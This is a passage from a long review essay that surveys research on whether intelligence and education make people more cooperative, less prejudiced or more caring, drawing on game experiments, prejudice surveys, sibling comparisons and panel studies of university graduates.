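| Higher-scoring | 0.5 | 60% | 30.0 | 30.2 |
| Lower-scoring | 0.5 | 77% | 27.9 | 25.2 |

In the longer game, 44% of the lower-scoring players always defected, though each would have earned about 7 units more per round by cooperating conditionally. Defecting also hurt their partners. In the shorter game, higher-scoring players earned almost the same from either strategy, and most of them always defected. Cooperation rates in this game were similarly low in both groups, except in one higher-scoring session, where cooperation kept growing.

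### Concern for others or self-interest?

The cooperation in these results looks much more strategic than altruistic. The higher-scoring players did not tend to cooperate more from the beginning or keep cooperating once it stopped benefiting them, though they should have done both if intelligence made people care more about their partners. Proto and colleagues concluded that intelligence changes how people respond to incentives, and rejected the idea that intelligent people are generally inclined to cooperate.

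In some sessions, the researchers also asked players about their motives. The two groups were about equally likely to agree that they cooperated because "I feel that is the right thing to do" or because "It makes me feel nice". These answers are weaker evidence than the players' behaviour, since people may misreport their motives and a modest sample can miss a real difference. They still suggest that many players in both groups had some moral motivation, though the experiment can't separate it from self-interest when both favour cooperating.

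Personality affected cooperation differently from intelligence. In sessions sorted by agreeableness, the trait closest to concern for others, which includes altruism and trust, the more agreeable groups were about 10 percentage points more cooperative with strangers at the start. That difference then largely disappeared, whereas intelligence affected what people did after they had learned how the game worked. In sessions sorted by conscientiousness, the more conscientious groups cooperated less, apparently because they were more cautious.

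The higher-scoring players didn't exploit the weaker reasoners in the mixed sessions, but exploitation would have paid badly, because even the weaker reasoners usually answered defection with defection. The experiment therefore supports Pinker's account of mutual restraint better than Singer's escalator. It shows that clever people are good at starting and sustaining mutually profitable cooperation with partners who can retaliate, but it doesn't show how they would treat someone who couldn't.

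### Players who know who is cleverer

In Proto's experiment, nobody knew how intelligent their partner was. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) reports a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which some players had this information. In it, 100 people in Germany played 26 repeated games with the same payoffs and a continuation probability of 0.75. In half the sessions, players saw their own score on the Raven test and a narrow range containing their partner's. In the other sessions, they saw neither.

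The 2021 working paper by Lambrecht and colleagues found that disclosure cut the odds of cooperating in the first round of a game by just over 70%. For someone who would otherwise cooperate 80% of the time, that means cooperating about 55% of the time. The effect was larger when the partners' scores were far apart, and it faded in the later games as players found that defecting didn't benefit them.

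The researchers attributed the fall to the higher-scoring partner in each pair, whose odds of cooperating dropped by more than 75%. They found no significant change for the lower-scoring partner, but their estimate was still a fall of about two-thirds, too imprecise to rule out chance, so the partners may have differed less than this suggests. The evidence that lower-scoring partners lost out is clearer, because their odds of cooperating in the first round and being met with defection rose by about 80%.

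The higher-scoring players may have held back for either of two reasons. In the published article, Lambrecht and colleagues say that these players trusted their partners less when they knew them to be less able. In the introduction to the working paper, they had instead said that the players were trying to earn more. The payoffs make distrust the more natural motive, since a player gains only 2 units by defecting against a cooperator but loses 13 by cooperating with a defector. *Intelligence, Errors and Strategic Choices in the Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, gives some independent support for distrust. It studied groups of mixed ability and emphasised attention and working memory over social preferences such as trust and altruism. It found that players become less forgiving when their partners are more likely to make mistakes.

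Under either explanation, the higher-scoring players were protecting or pursuing their own earnings. A player who cared a great deal about her partner would accept some risk of earning 12, since her partner would then earn 50. The finding also limits what one can infer from the mixed sessions at Warwick, where the stronger reasoners treated the weaker ones well without knowing which players were weaker.

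In a different game from the same project, a battle of the sexes, disclosure sometimes made higher-scoring players more accommodating. When a player's preferred outcome was worth 48 and the other 25, disclosure led higher-scoring players to insist more often on their own preference. When the other outcome was worth only 12, they tended to give way, and the odds that the lower-scoring partner got the preferred outcome rose by 37%. Lambrecht and colleagues suggested that the higher-scoring players might dislike inequality and be compensating their partners, or that the difference in scores helped both players settle who should yield. The second explanation requires no generosity, because a player who yields still gets 12 rather than the nothing that comes from failing to agree.

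### Universities, twins and truck drivers

Older evidence also links intelligence to cooperation but is less able to isolate the effect of intelligence. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative* (2008), the economist Garett Jones compared repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. Jones suggested that the more intelligent groups were implicitly following the advice in Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* that people who want to cooperate should be patient and perceptive.

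Universities with high SAT scores differ from others in many ways. For example, their students may come from richer families and may expect to meet again in their careers. Proto and colleagues made this criticism of Jones's analysis, though they considered his result broadly consistent with their own. An association between averages can also be much stronger than the association between individuals.

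Experiments that tested each player's intelligence have given mixed results. Terhune (1974) had pairs play 150 rounds and found a correlation of only 0.1 between a pair's average test score and how often both cooperated, which was not statistically significant. Segal and Hershberger (1999) had twins play 100 rounds against each other and found a moderate correlation of 0.31, which accounts for about 10% of the variance. However, twins have reasons to cooperate that strangers lack.

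In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) studied about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States. The trainees played a prisoner's dilemma in which the first player could send money to an anonymous partner, who could then send money back. The researchers added to whatever either player sent. Trainees with higher cognitive scores were more likely to send money when they moved first. When they moved second, they sent more than other trainees did if the first player had sent them money, and less if he hadn't. They were also better at predicting what other people would do.

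Pinker relied on Jones and Burks in *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, and concluded that a society that becomes more intelligent may also become more cooperative. Their studies support this historical claim only indirectly, because they compare people living at the same time, who play games with money the experimenter has given them under rules the experimenter enforces.

The truck drivers complicate the purely selfish explanation, however. Proto and colleagues noted that the more intelligent trainees were further from the behaviour that game theory predicts for selfish players, though one might have expected them to be closer. Trusting a partner could still have been a good investment for the more intelligent first movers, because they predicted others well. But a selfish second mover would have sent nothing back, because the game ended with his move and his partner would never know who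 he was.

This seems to be a real case of more intelligent people cooperating more when nobody could repay them. But the same trainees were less generous to people who hadn't trusted them. They were reciprocating, returning good for good and bad for bad, which differs from caring how the other person fares. The correlation also doesn't show that they reasoned their way to reciprocity. They may have been better at adjusting to each situation, or have learned from experience that people who return favours do well.

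### Cooperation that nobody can repay

The evidence from other one-shot games is unclear. *Altruistic behavior as a costly signal of general intelligence* (Millet and Dewitte, 2007) found that people who gave unconditionally tended to have higher intelligence scores. Millet and Dewitte proposed that intelligent people can better afford such gifts because they expect to recover the money in other ways. If so, a more intelligent person, like a richer one, could give more without caring more.

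*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Yamagishi, Li and colleagues, 2014) identified people closer to the consistent egoist Singer worried about. In the study, 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs played several economic games. Thirty-one of them (7%) consistently kept everything for themselves. This group had high IQs and preferred to think before deciding. Another 39 were almost as selfish, but they seemed to act on impulse and had a different psychological profile.

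The egoists were a small minority, and plenty of intelligent people must have been among the other 93%, so the study doesn't show that intelligent people are usually selfish. It does show that some people reason well and, at least when playing anonymously for money, see no reason to share. Both kinds of selfish person also made money in the one-shot games, whereas in Proto's longer games the players who always defected mostly lost by it. A researcher who measures only repeated games could therefore mistake the calculating egoists for kind people, because they would cooperate out of self-interest.

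Anonymous games are a severe test of cooperation and may be unrepresentative, because most people rarely deal with someone who cannot identify them. Some players may not fully believe an experimenter who promises anonymity. If more intelligent players are more likely to understand that their choices have no later consequences, differences in cooperation rates will partly reflect differences in understanding. Confused players may give money because they think it will come back to them.

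### Does thinking make people selfish?

The comparisons so far have been between people, but experiments can also vary how much similar people think before choosing. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) argued in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. In co-author Joshua Greene's dual-process view, the role of slow thinking is to overrule quick moral reactions.

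"Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed" (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies. In one-shot public goods games with four players, people who decided faster contributed more. Generous people might just find the decision easier, so the researchers randomly assigned some participants to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least 10 seconds. Those under time pressure contributed more. In other studies, people gave more after writing about a time when their intuition had served them well than after writing about a time when careful reasoning had.

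Their explanation was that everyday life consists largely of repeated games, in which people usually do better by cooperating, so they make a habit of it. They bring this habit into the laboratory, but with a little thought they realize that this particular stranger can't reward them. If this is right, reflection has the opposite effect from the one Singer expected, at least at first, because it allows people to notice when they can safely be selfish.

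*Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2017) tested the time-pressure result in 21 laboratories that had committed in advance to the same procedure and analysis. Among everyone assigned to the two conditions, people under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, which is effectively no difference. In the same comparison in the original data, people under time pressure contributed 8.6 points more.

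The replication also showed how the original result could have arisen. About 66% of the participants under time pressure failed to answer in time, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. When the replicators excluded everyone who had missed their time limit, as the original researchers had, the people under time pressure appeared to contribute about 10 points more. But this compares the quickest third of one group with nearly all of the other. People who can read the instructions and choose within 10 seconds may already have been more generous, or more familiar with such games. This selection effect can make two randomly assigned groups look different even if time pressure changes nobody's decision.

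Time pressure is only one way to encourage intuition, so a null result for it doesn't rule out that intuition increases cooperation. In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), published before the replication, Rand combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. In some of these studies, participants had a second task to occupy their attention or were asked to rely on their feelings. As his theory predicts, he found 17.3% more cooperation under conditions that favoured intuition when cooperating could not benefit the player, and no significant difference when it could.

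A larger meta-analysis weakened this conclusion. *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited* (Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a smaller positive effect. The effect was no longer detectable without six experiments that had told participants to rely on emotion instead of reason. Besides discouraging thinking, this instruction may suggest that the experimenter hopes for a warm-hearted choice.

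Current evidence suggests that a brief pause for thought has little average effect on whether people cooperate with strangers. This counts equally against the claim that reflection exposes an underlying selfishness and the hope that a moment's reasoning makes people kinder. It is much weaker evidence about the escalator, which is supposed to work through years of argument with people who demand reasons. A participant who spends ten extra seconds alone at a screen deciding how to divide 40 cents gets no such argument.

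## Are more intelligent people less prejudiced or more caring?

Surveys of prejudice test whether intelligence goes with a wider moral circle more directly than anonymous games do, because they ask how people feel about particular kinds of people, while players in anonymous games know almost nothing about each other. On average, more intelligent people express less dislike of ethnic minorities but more dislike of some other groups, and surveys that ask about many groups find little difference in total dislike. Most of this research records what people say about others rather than how they treat them.

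### Childhood intelligence and adult racism

Hodson and Busseri (2012), in *Bright Minds and Dark Attitudes*, used two British studies of 15,874 people in total, one of people born in a single week of March 1958 and the other of people born in a single week of April 1970. The participants took intelligence tests at age 10 or 11. At 30 or 33, they rated five statements about race, such as "I wouldn't mind working with people from other races". Those who had scored higher as children were less racist as adults by this measure.

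| Group | Correlation between intelligence and racism | Link after controls | Share of the link that ran through social conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men born in 1958 | −0.19 | −0.11 | 92% |
| Women born in 1958 | −0.17 | −0.07 | 100% |
| Men born in 1970 | −0.24 | −0.17 | 92% |
| Women born in 1970 | −0.29 | −0.25 | 41% |

The analysis controlled for the social class of participants' parents and for participants' own social class and education. The link after controls is the change in racism, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in intelligence. It was weaker than the simple correlation in every group but never disappeared. Controlling for education makes this a demanding test, since intelligence might reduce racism partly by keeping people in education. The effect is still small. Based on the simple correlations, childhood intelligence accounted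 for 3% to 8% of the variance in adult racism.

Hodson and Busseri also expressed the link in a way that makes it look larger. They reported that, among people born in 1970, 62% of boys and 65% of girls with below-median intelligence grew up to have above-median racism. They calculated these percentages by adding half the correlation to 50%, a conversion called the binomial effect size display, rather than by counting people. If both traits were normally distributed, the same correlations would give about 58% and 59%.

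Social conservatism accounted for most of the link. The studies measured it with statements about obeying authority, punishing criminals and the proper roles of men and women. Hodson and Busseri suggested that such views attract less intelligent people by offering stability and order, and then encourage hostility to outsiders. But the participants answered the questions about conservatism and race at the same age, so the data cannot show that conservatism came first.

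If the suggestion is right, it gives little support to Singer's escalator. A clever child could grow up less conservative, and therefore less racist, without reasoning about why a stranger's interests matter. She might instead pick up her attitudes from the people she meets as an adult. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*, describes research in which the link between childhood intelligence and progressive attitudes depended heavily on going to college.

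Hodson and Busseri then reanalysed data on 254 American undergraduates. Students who were better at abstract reasoning expressed less prejudice against gay people, and the link (−0.36) was stronger than in Britain. Authoritarian attitudes accounted for about 44% of the link, and knowing more gay people accounted for 11%. The role of personal acquaintance, though small, fits Kumar and May's account of how straight people came to accept gay strangers.

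Hodson and Busseri doubted that intelligent people are just better at hiding their prejudice, because it doesn't take great intelligence to know the acceptable answer to a blunt question about race. They also cited research that doesn't support this idea, including a survey that used chance to disguise each person's answer so that respondents could be frank.

Other research agrees with their findings for the groups that psychologists usually study. Wodtke (2016) noted several studies in which people with higher ability were less prejudiced against black people. *Does Lower Cognitive Ability Predict Greater Prejudice?*, a review in Current Directions in Psychological Science, found solid evidence for the general pattern.

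### Prejudice against other groups

Psychologists usually study prejudice against disadvantaged groups, but Brandt and Crawford (2016) looked at a wider range of groups in *Answering unresolved questions about the relationship between cognitive ability and prejudice*. In a representative survey, 5,914 Americans took a ten-word vocabulary test, a rough measure of intelligence, and rated 24 groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

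People with lower scores on the vocabulary test felt colder towards groups that Americans generally regard as liberal or unconventional, and groups people have little choice about belonging to, such as ethnic minorities. People with higher scores felt colder towards groups with a conservative or conventional image, and groups that people seem to join by choice. Christian fundamentalists are an example of both. Total bias was about the same at both ends of the ability range. Brandt told Medical Xpress (2016) that cognitive ability does not seem to make people immune to expressing prejudice, but added that a vocabulary test is an incomplete measure of that ability.

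Whether more or less intelligent people come out as more prejudiced overall depends on which groups a survey asks about. If it asked about ten ethnic minorities and one religious movement, less intelligent people would probably come out as more prejudiced, and a survey with the opposite mix would probably give the opposite result. In a later review, *Studying a Heterogeneous Array of Target Groups Can Help Us Understand Prejudice* (2019), Brandt and Crawford recommended asking members of the public to name the groups in their society and using those. This prevents researchers from choosing groups that suit their theory. But it also gives dislike of nerds, who appeared on one such list, the same weight as dislike of African Americans, which has done far more harm.

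The review did find that agreeable people were less prejudiced against many kinds of groups, including high-status ones. Agreeableness also made players in Proto's experiment more cooperative with strangers at the start.

### Beliefs and ethnicity

Brandt and Crawford's result largely cancels out Hodson and Busseri's if disliking someone for his beliefs is as bad as disliking him for his ethnicity. Brandt and Crawford did not assume that it is. They defined prejudice as a negative evaluation of a group, or of a person because of his group, which leaves open whether the evaluation is justified. They wrote that prejudice against vulnerable groups may be the most vile kind.

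A person can change his beliefs but not his skin colour, as a reader pointed out under a post about the study by Stewart-Williams, *Intelligence and Prejudice*. Beliefs are also evidence of what someone will do. A voter who thinks that Christian fundamentalists would restrict other people's freedom has a reason to oppose them, and her thermometer rating may reflect only her opinion of fundamentalism. The consistency test from Singer's account also distinguishes disliking people for their beliefs from disliking them for their skin colour. Someone can apply the rule "think less of people who support harmful policies" to herself, but Lincoln's argument about slavery refutes the rule "think less of people with darker skin".

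These arguments have limits. Most people get their religion from their parents, and they can lose their family if they leave it. A fundamentalist who considers atheism harmful can also appeal to the rule about harmful policies, so the rule doesn't show that more intelligent people have chosen better targets. And people have persecuted heretics and political opponents as cruelly as they have persecuted ethnic minorities.

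A thermometer rating doesn't show whether someone merely disapproves of a group or wants to persecute it. Two people could give fundamentalists the same cold rating, even if one thinks their suffering matters as much as anyone's and the other wants them in prison. We don't know how common each attitude is, so it seems reasonable to count lower ethnic prejudice as a moral advantage of more intelligent people, and to treat their greater dislike of conservative groups as offsetting only part of it.

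### Political animosity

More intelligent people also distinguish more sharply between political allies and opponents. Cassario, Vallabha and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, But Not Cognitive Reflection Predicts Expressing Greater Political Animosity*, analysed data from 9,035 respondents to the 2012 and 2016 rounds of the American National Election Study. Averaged over all the groups they rated, people with higher cognitive ability felt about as warmly as others did, but the gap between their feelings towards the two sides was wider.

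The table below gives that gap in thermometer degrees. Each figure is the researchers' estimate of how much colder people would feel towards a group at the opposite end of the political spectrum than towards one at their own end. "Lower" and "higher" mean one standard deviation below and above average ability.

| Respondents | Lower ability | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, 2012 | 12 | 38 |
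| Liberals, 2016 | 30 | 51 |
| Conservatives, 2012 | 34 | 44 |
| Conservatives, 2016 | 34 | 33 |

Among liberals, the gap was much wider for those with higher ability. Among conservatives, it was somewhat wider in 2012 and no wider in 2016. Cassario and colleagues suggested that more intelligent people know more about politics and can better tell which groups share their values. If so, less able liberals may be just as ready to dislike their opponents but less sure who those opponents are, and the result would reflect less badly on intelligent people. But nothing in the figures suggests that the detachment Pinker expected from abstract thinking makes people warmer towards those who disagree with them.

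Willingness to stop and think is different from ability. Psychologists measure this willingness with short maths riddles that have a tempting wrong answer. Cassario and colleagues found no link between success at these riddles and political animosity among 3,498 Americans who had visited a psychology research website. The participants said which of two groups they preferred instead of rating each group separately, which may partly explain the different result.

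### Do more intelligent people care more?

Studies that ask people directly about their moral values have given conflicting results. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports two studies by Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates, in which 1,320 British adults completed a moral questionnaire and reasoning tests. The questionnaire comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgements rest on six kinds of intuition: care, equality, proportionality (people should get what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well statements describe them, such as statements about compassion for people who suffer (care) or standing by one's group or country (loyalty).

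In both studies, people who did better on the reasoning tests scored lower on all six moral foundations. The links were modest, but they held for verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, and for both men and women. Zakharin and Bates concluded that higher ability may suppress moral intuitions in general.

A lower score on loyalty could support the escalator view, since Singer wanted people to stop favouring their own society merely because it is theirs. A lower score on care is harder to reconcile with that view because, at face value, it means that more intelligent people care less about suffering. But they might instead think of exceptions more readily. Someone who devotes her life to helping the poor may hesitate to endorse a sweeping statement about compassion because she has seen it lead to bad policies. Or more intelligent people may be less willing to agree strongly with any statement,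 which would lower all six scores without any difference in values. The uniform pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a real weakening of moral feeling.

A much larger study of 15,522 Australians, by Jeromy Anglim and Andrew Marty, found a weak link in the opposite direction. Those with higher intelligence placed more emphasis on benevolence (helping others) and universalism (understanding and tolerance), and less on security, tradition and conformity (Hedrih, 2024, *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*).

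The British and Australian results may be compatible. Researchers usually score the type of questionnaire that Anglim and Marty used by comparing each answer with that person's average answer. This shows which values the person puts first and removes the effect of any general reluctance to agree. More intelligent people could therefore rate helping others lower than less intelligent people do, but still rank it higher among their own values.

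In the Australian study, the links with benevolence and universalism came entirely from crystallised intelligence, meaning accumulated knowledge and skills such as vocabulary. Fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, was linked only to placing less value on security and tradition. If reasoning power alone widened concern, we would expect fluid intelligence to be linked to universalism too. Knowledge seems to matter more, and that may include knowing which values one's society approves of.

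### Ability and trolley problems

Greene's dual-process view implies that better reasoners should be more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, because it attributes that choice to deliberate thought. Bostyn, De keersmaecker and colleagues tested this in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, which reports three studies with 675 people, about two-thirds of them Belgian students and the rest North American online workers. The participants took a test of logic or vocabulary and judged dilemmas similar to the trolley cases.

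Across the three studies, the correlation between ability and approval of the sacrifice was −0.02. Bostyn and colleagues calculated that the absence of a link was about seven times as credible as the positive link they had expected. That figure depends on how strong a link one expected beforehand, but the other assumptions also favoured no link, by factors of about 3 to 200.

In earlier studies, people with more empathic concern tended to reject the sacrifice, so approving of it is not a sign of caring more. The result is instead evidence about whether reasoning leads people to the same moral conclusions, as Pinker expected and as Bentham's Bulldog's argument from moral insight would suggest. Ability was not associated with either answer to this disputed question, but that is only weak evidence against convergence, because the participants judged only invented emergencies and the students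 probably differed less in ability than the general population. Bostyn and colleagues added that ability might still be associated with impartial beneficence, the readiness to help strangers as much as people close to oneself. Impartial beneficence is much closer than approval of the sacrifice to what Singer meant by wider concern.

### Does ability correct bias or serve it?

Reasoning can improve people's values only if they follow arguments to conclusions they dislike. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, tested whether skill with numbers helps people do this. Some participants saw results from a trial of a skin cream for rashes. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of the 300 patients who used the cream got better, as did 80 of the 100 who didn't. More users than non-users got better, but only 67% of users improved, compared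 with 80% of the others, so the cream seems to make the rash worse. Participants with high numeracy, the ability and inclination to use numerical information, were much better at this kind of problem.

Other participants saw the same kind of data presented as evidence about whether a gun-control law had reduced crime. Their answers divided along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan proposed that people use their skill selectively to protect beliefs that matter to their group, which he called motivated numeracy. If this tendency is general, greater ability could make a slaveholder better at finding flaws in abolitionist arguments without making him more critical of his own.

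Several later studies failed to confirm the effect. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 western Europeans a similar task about immigration policy. The participants' politics influenced their answers, but the highly numerate were no more divided than the rest. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical paper on Kahan's experiment, lists three more studies from 2021 and 2022 that did not find such effects.

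Part of the dispute is about what counts as a fair replication. After Ballarini and Sloman reported an early failure to replicate the result, a guest post on the website of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project (2017) questioned whether they had repeated the same experiment. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro and colleagues (2023) took concerns about the earlier replications into account, tested a large representative sample of Americans, and also found no link.

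Even the original pattern need not involve loyalty to a group. Someone with good reason to believe that a law works should look more closely at a table suggesting that it failed, and a more numerate person is better able to check the table.

The evidence therefore does not establish that ability makes political bias worse, but Stagnaro and colleagues did not find that more numerate people were less biased either.

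### Helping and crime

The researchers who ran these surveys and experiments did not observe how anyone treated other people. Research on everyday helping comes a little closer. *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life, study finds* (Tyshko, 2020) describes a study by Qingke Guo and colleagues of 518 undergraduates at two Chinese colleges. Students with higher fluid intelligence reported doing more to help others. They also reported more empathy and were more likely to regard being moral as central to who they are, and the researchers thought these two traits explained the link between intelligence and helping.

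However, the students were describing their own behaviour. A student who thinks of herself as moral may remember her good deeds more readily, so a flattering self-image could produce both answers. Reports from friends or records of hours volunteered would be better evidence.

Criminal records measure conduct imperfectly. Criminologists have long found that people with convictions score somewhat lower on intelligence tests, on average, than people without. Poverty, trouble at school and a higher chance of getting caught may each explain part of the difference. Suppose that 10% of men commit a burglary, whatever their intelligence, and that the police catch half of the less intelligent burglars but only 30% of the more intelligent ones. Then 5% of the less intelligent men and 3% of the more intelligent men would have a conviction.

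Even if more intelligent people commit fewer crimes, they may not care more about victims. Crime often pays badly and can lead to prison, so someone who is good at foreseeing consequences has selfish reasons to avoid it. To separate concern for others from prudence, researchers would have to study harms that are legal or almost impossible to detect. One-shot anonymous games come closest, and their results on intelligence are mixed.

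## Does education improve values and conduct?

Aaronson's case against practical orthogonality rested on education more than on intelligence, because he thought that learning makes people morally better. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, notes that researchers have consistently found since the 1950s that more educated people express more liberal cultural attitudes. University may have changed their minds, but there may also be a selection effect, since families that send their children to university may raise them to be more liberal. Or a degree may matter only because it leads to a different job and different friends.

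### Separating education from selection

Researchers can remove the influence of shared family background by comparing siblings. Two sisters who grew up together had the same parents, household income and neighbourhood. If one went to university and the other didn't, nothing they shared can explain why their views now differ. Researchers average this difference over many families. The method can't account for things that siblings don't share, so if the sister who went to university was already more open-minded, researchers will wrongly credit university with the difference. It can also understate the effect, because a graduate may change her sister's mind.

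Another way is to compare the same people before and after university. Suppose that future graduates average 40 points on a scale of prejudice at age 16 and 30 at 26, while people who never go to university average 50 and then 46. The groups are 16 points apart at 26, but they were already 10 points apart at 16. The graduates' scores fell by 10 points and the others' by 4, so the estimated effect of university is a 6-point reduction. This method accounts for any constant difference between the groups' scores. The estimate is wrong if the graduates would have changed faster anyway, as a clever teenager from a strict home might have.

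Researchers can also study laws that raise the school-leaving age, which make some children stay at school longer than slightly older children did, whatever their families are like. *Does university make you more liberal?* (Scott, 2022) summarises several European studies of this kind. Gelepithis and Giani found that extra schooling reduced racial prejudice, and Cavaille and Marshall found that it reduced hostility to immigration, but Finseraas and colleagues found no effect on attitudes to immigration in Norway. Raising the leaving age by a year typically increased average schooling by only about four months. The results mostly concern teenagers who would otherwise have left early, so they are a poor guide to the effects of university.

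### British siblings

Simon used two linked surveys that followed British households between 1994 and 2020. She measured attitudes on scales from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more support for equal roles for men and women, more concern about the environment or more left-wing economic views. The table gives the gap between graduates and non-graduates in scale points. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from her standard errors, which show roughly which effects are compatible with the sibling data.

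| Attitude | No controls | Controls for background, earlier views and occupation | Siblings compared | Range for siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gender roles | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.08 to 0.18 |
| Environmental concern | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.12 | −0.35 to 0.11 |
| Left-wing economics | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.14 |

Simon concluded that graduates hold more liberal cultural attitudes mainly because people whose early lives inclined them to liberal views are more likely to get degrees. Studying for a degree has only a small effect of its own, and this effect isn't always in the liberal direction.

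The evidence that selection matters is stronger than the evidence for any precise estimate of education's remaining effect. The sibling comparison included 1,278 people for gender roles and 268 for the environment. For gender roles, the uncertainty range runs from a slightly negative effect to one as large as the estimate with ordinary controls. Simon argued that her sibling estimates for cultural attitudes would have been statistically significant in a sample as large as her full one. But this assumes that a larger sample would have produced the same estimates, which a small sample cannot establish.

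### The same people before and after a degree

Scott followed people born in Britain in one week of April 1970, the younger of the two groups that Hodson and Busseri studied. His main analysis covered 1,520 people who had answered the relevant questions at every stage from birth to age 42. He compared their views at 16 with their adult views. He measured authoritarianism with statements such as one supporting the death penalty for some crimes. Getting a degree reduced authoritarianism by about 0.3 standard deviations and racial prejudice by about 0.15.

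A fall of 0.15 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population on racial prejudice to about the 44th percentile. The effect on prejudice was weaker when Scott's comparison excluded people who had finished school without good qualifications. The changes appeared by early adulthood and then lasted, which suggests they were not a brief student fashion.

Degrees also moved people to the right on economic questions, such as whether the government should redistribute income to the less well off. The shift was about 0.15 standard deviations in the main analysis, and about 0.35 when Scott filled in the missing answers of nearly 16,000 people with statistical estimates. He quoted Gelepithis and Giani's summary of this pattern, that university "fosters norms of inclusion, while eroding norms of solidarity". Many economists would say that a graduate who opposes redistribution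 may be right about what helps the poor. But Scott thought graduates' higher incomes might explain part of the shift, and it would be odd to count that part as moral progress.

### Why the estimates differ

*Does College Influence Sociopolitical Attitudes?* (Campbell and Horowitz, 2016) also compared siblings, this time in the United States. It found that a four-year degree increased support for civil liberties and gender equality, but that family background accounted for the apparent effect on whether people were liberal or conservative overall. The General Social Survey, one of the paper's sources, asks whether people such as racists and opponents of religion should be allowed to give a public speech. Someone who says yes is supporting civil liberties for people she may despise, which is a better sign of impartiality than warm feelings towards groups that graduates already like.

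Simon and Scott seem to disagree because they estimated different things. Simon adjusted for people's occupations, so her figures leave out changes that came from graduates' jobs. Scott deliberately included those changes, along with the effects of moving to a new area or starting a family. If a graduate becomes more tolerant because she works in a mixed office in London, her change counts in Scott's estimate but not fully in Simon's. Simon's estimate is closer to the effect of studying itself, but only Scott's can be used to predict how more degrees would change a society's attitudes.

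The two studies also asked about different attitudes and covered different generations. Most of Scott's graduates went to university around 1990, when far fewer people did. Simon's results include people who studied much later, when liberal views on gender were common among non-graduates too. Simon's sibling estimates are also so imprecise that the two sets of results might not conflict even if the studies were otherwise the same.

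Other studies have found smaller changes or none. Lancee and Sarrasin, whose work Scott discusses, followed people in Switzerland and found that their views of immigrants hardly changed as they moved through education, though only 7% of the sample went to university. Stephen Vaisey, who co-wrote American research reported by Higher Ed Dive, said that people who go to college are a bit less likely to be moderates but show no sign of a shift towards liberal views.

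Most of the gap between graduates and non-graduates probably comes from selection, though a degree also seems to cause a modest fall in ethnic prejudice and authoritarianism, at least in some times and places. This gives premise 2 some support, but much less than Aaronson would need to show that education makes people substantially better. It also doesn't show that reasoning was the part of education that caused the fall.

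### Intelligence without college

If education changes people's values through reasoning, the people who reason best should change most. Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, using families from the Minnesota Twin Family Study. In the first of the two parts Petrova describes, 3,291 middle-aged parents took intelligence tests and answered questions about obscenity, religious authority and strict discipline of children. Among parents who had been to college, the more intelligent were much less traditional, but intelligence made little difference among those who had stopped at high school.

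The second part followed 2,769 of their children, who answered questions at 17, 24 and 29. At 17, intelligence was unrelated to traditional attitudes. The teenagers who would later attend a four-year university were, if anything, slightly more traditional than the rest. Isen and colleagues suggested that conventional teenagers are more willing to do what teachers and parents expect, which helps them get into college.

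People who never went to college became slightly more traditional in their twenties, and their intelligence did not predict how much they changed. People who went to college became less traditional, especially if they continued to graduate or professional school, and the more intelligent students accounted for most of the change.

This is hard to explain by selection on earlier opinions, since the future students started out more traditional. It also counts against the idea that intelligence liberalises people by itself. But people who skip college tend to marry and have children earlier, which might make them more conventional. More intelligent students may also choose different colleges or harder courses. Most of the participants were white and lived in the upper Midwest. The questions were about private conduct, and becoming less worried about obscenity, for example, doesn't show that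 someone cares more about strangers.

The link between intelligence and nontraditional attitudes may also have been partly hidden at 17. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness* (2022) describes problem behaviours that were more common among less intelligent adolescents and that obscured this link. A teenager may reject authority because he has thought about it or because he enjoys breaking rules, and it is hard to distinguish these motives with a questionnaire. A link that was there all along may become visible as rebellious teenagers grow up, but this can't easily explain why it became visible only among people who went to college.

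British evidence suggests a somewhat larger role for intelligence. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* covers people born in 1970, as does Hodson and Busseri's study. Educational qualifications explained only part of the link between intelligence at 10 and liberal attitudes at 30, and social class explained none of it. However, qualifications are a crude measure of someone's experience of education, and the paper covers a wider range of attitudes than Hodson and Busseri's study.

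### Reasoning or absorbing norms?

The Minnesota result has two main explanations. Isen and colleagues proposed that colleges encourage students to question accepted opinions, and that abler students benefit more from this. Such students would be reasoning their way to new views, roughly as Singer expected. The other explanation, norm absorption, is that abler students are better at working out which opinions earn respect at their institution, and adopt them. If so, the same students would have become more traditional at a college that admired tradition.

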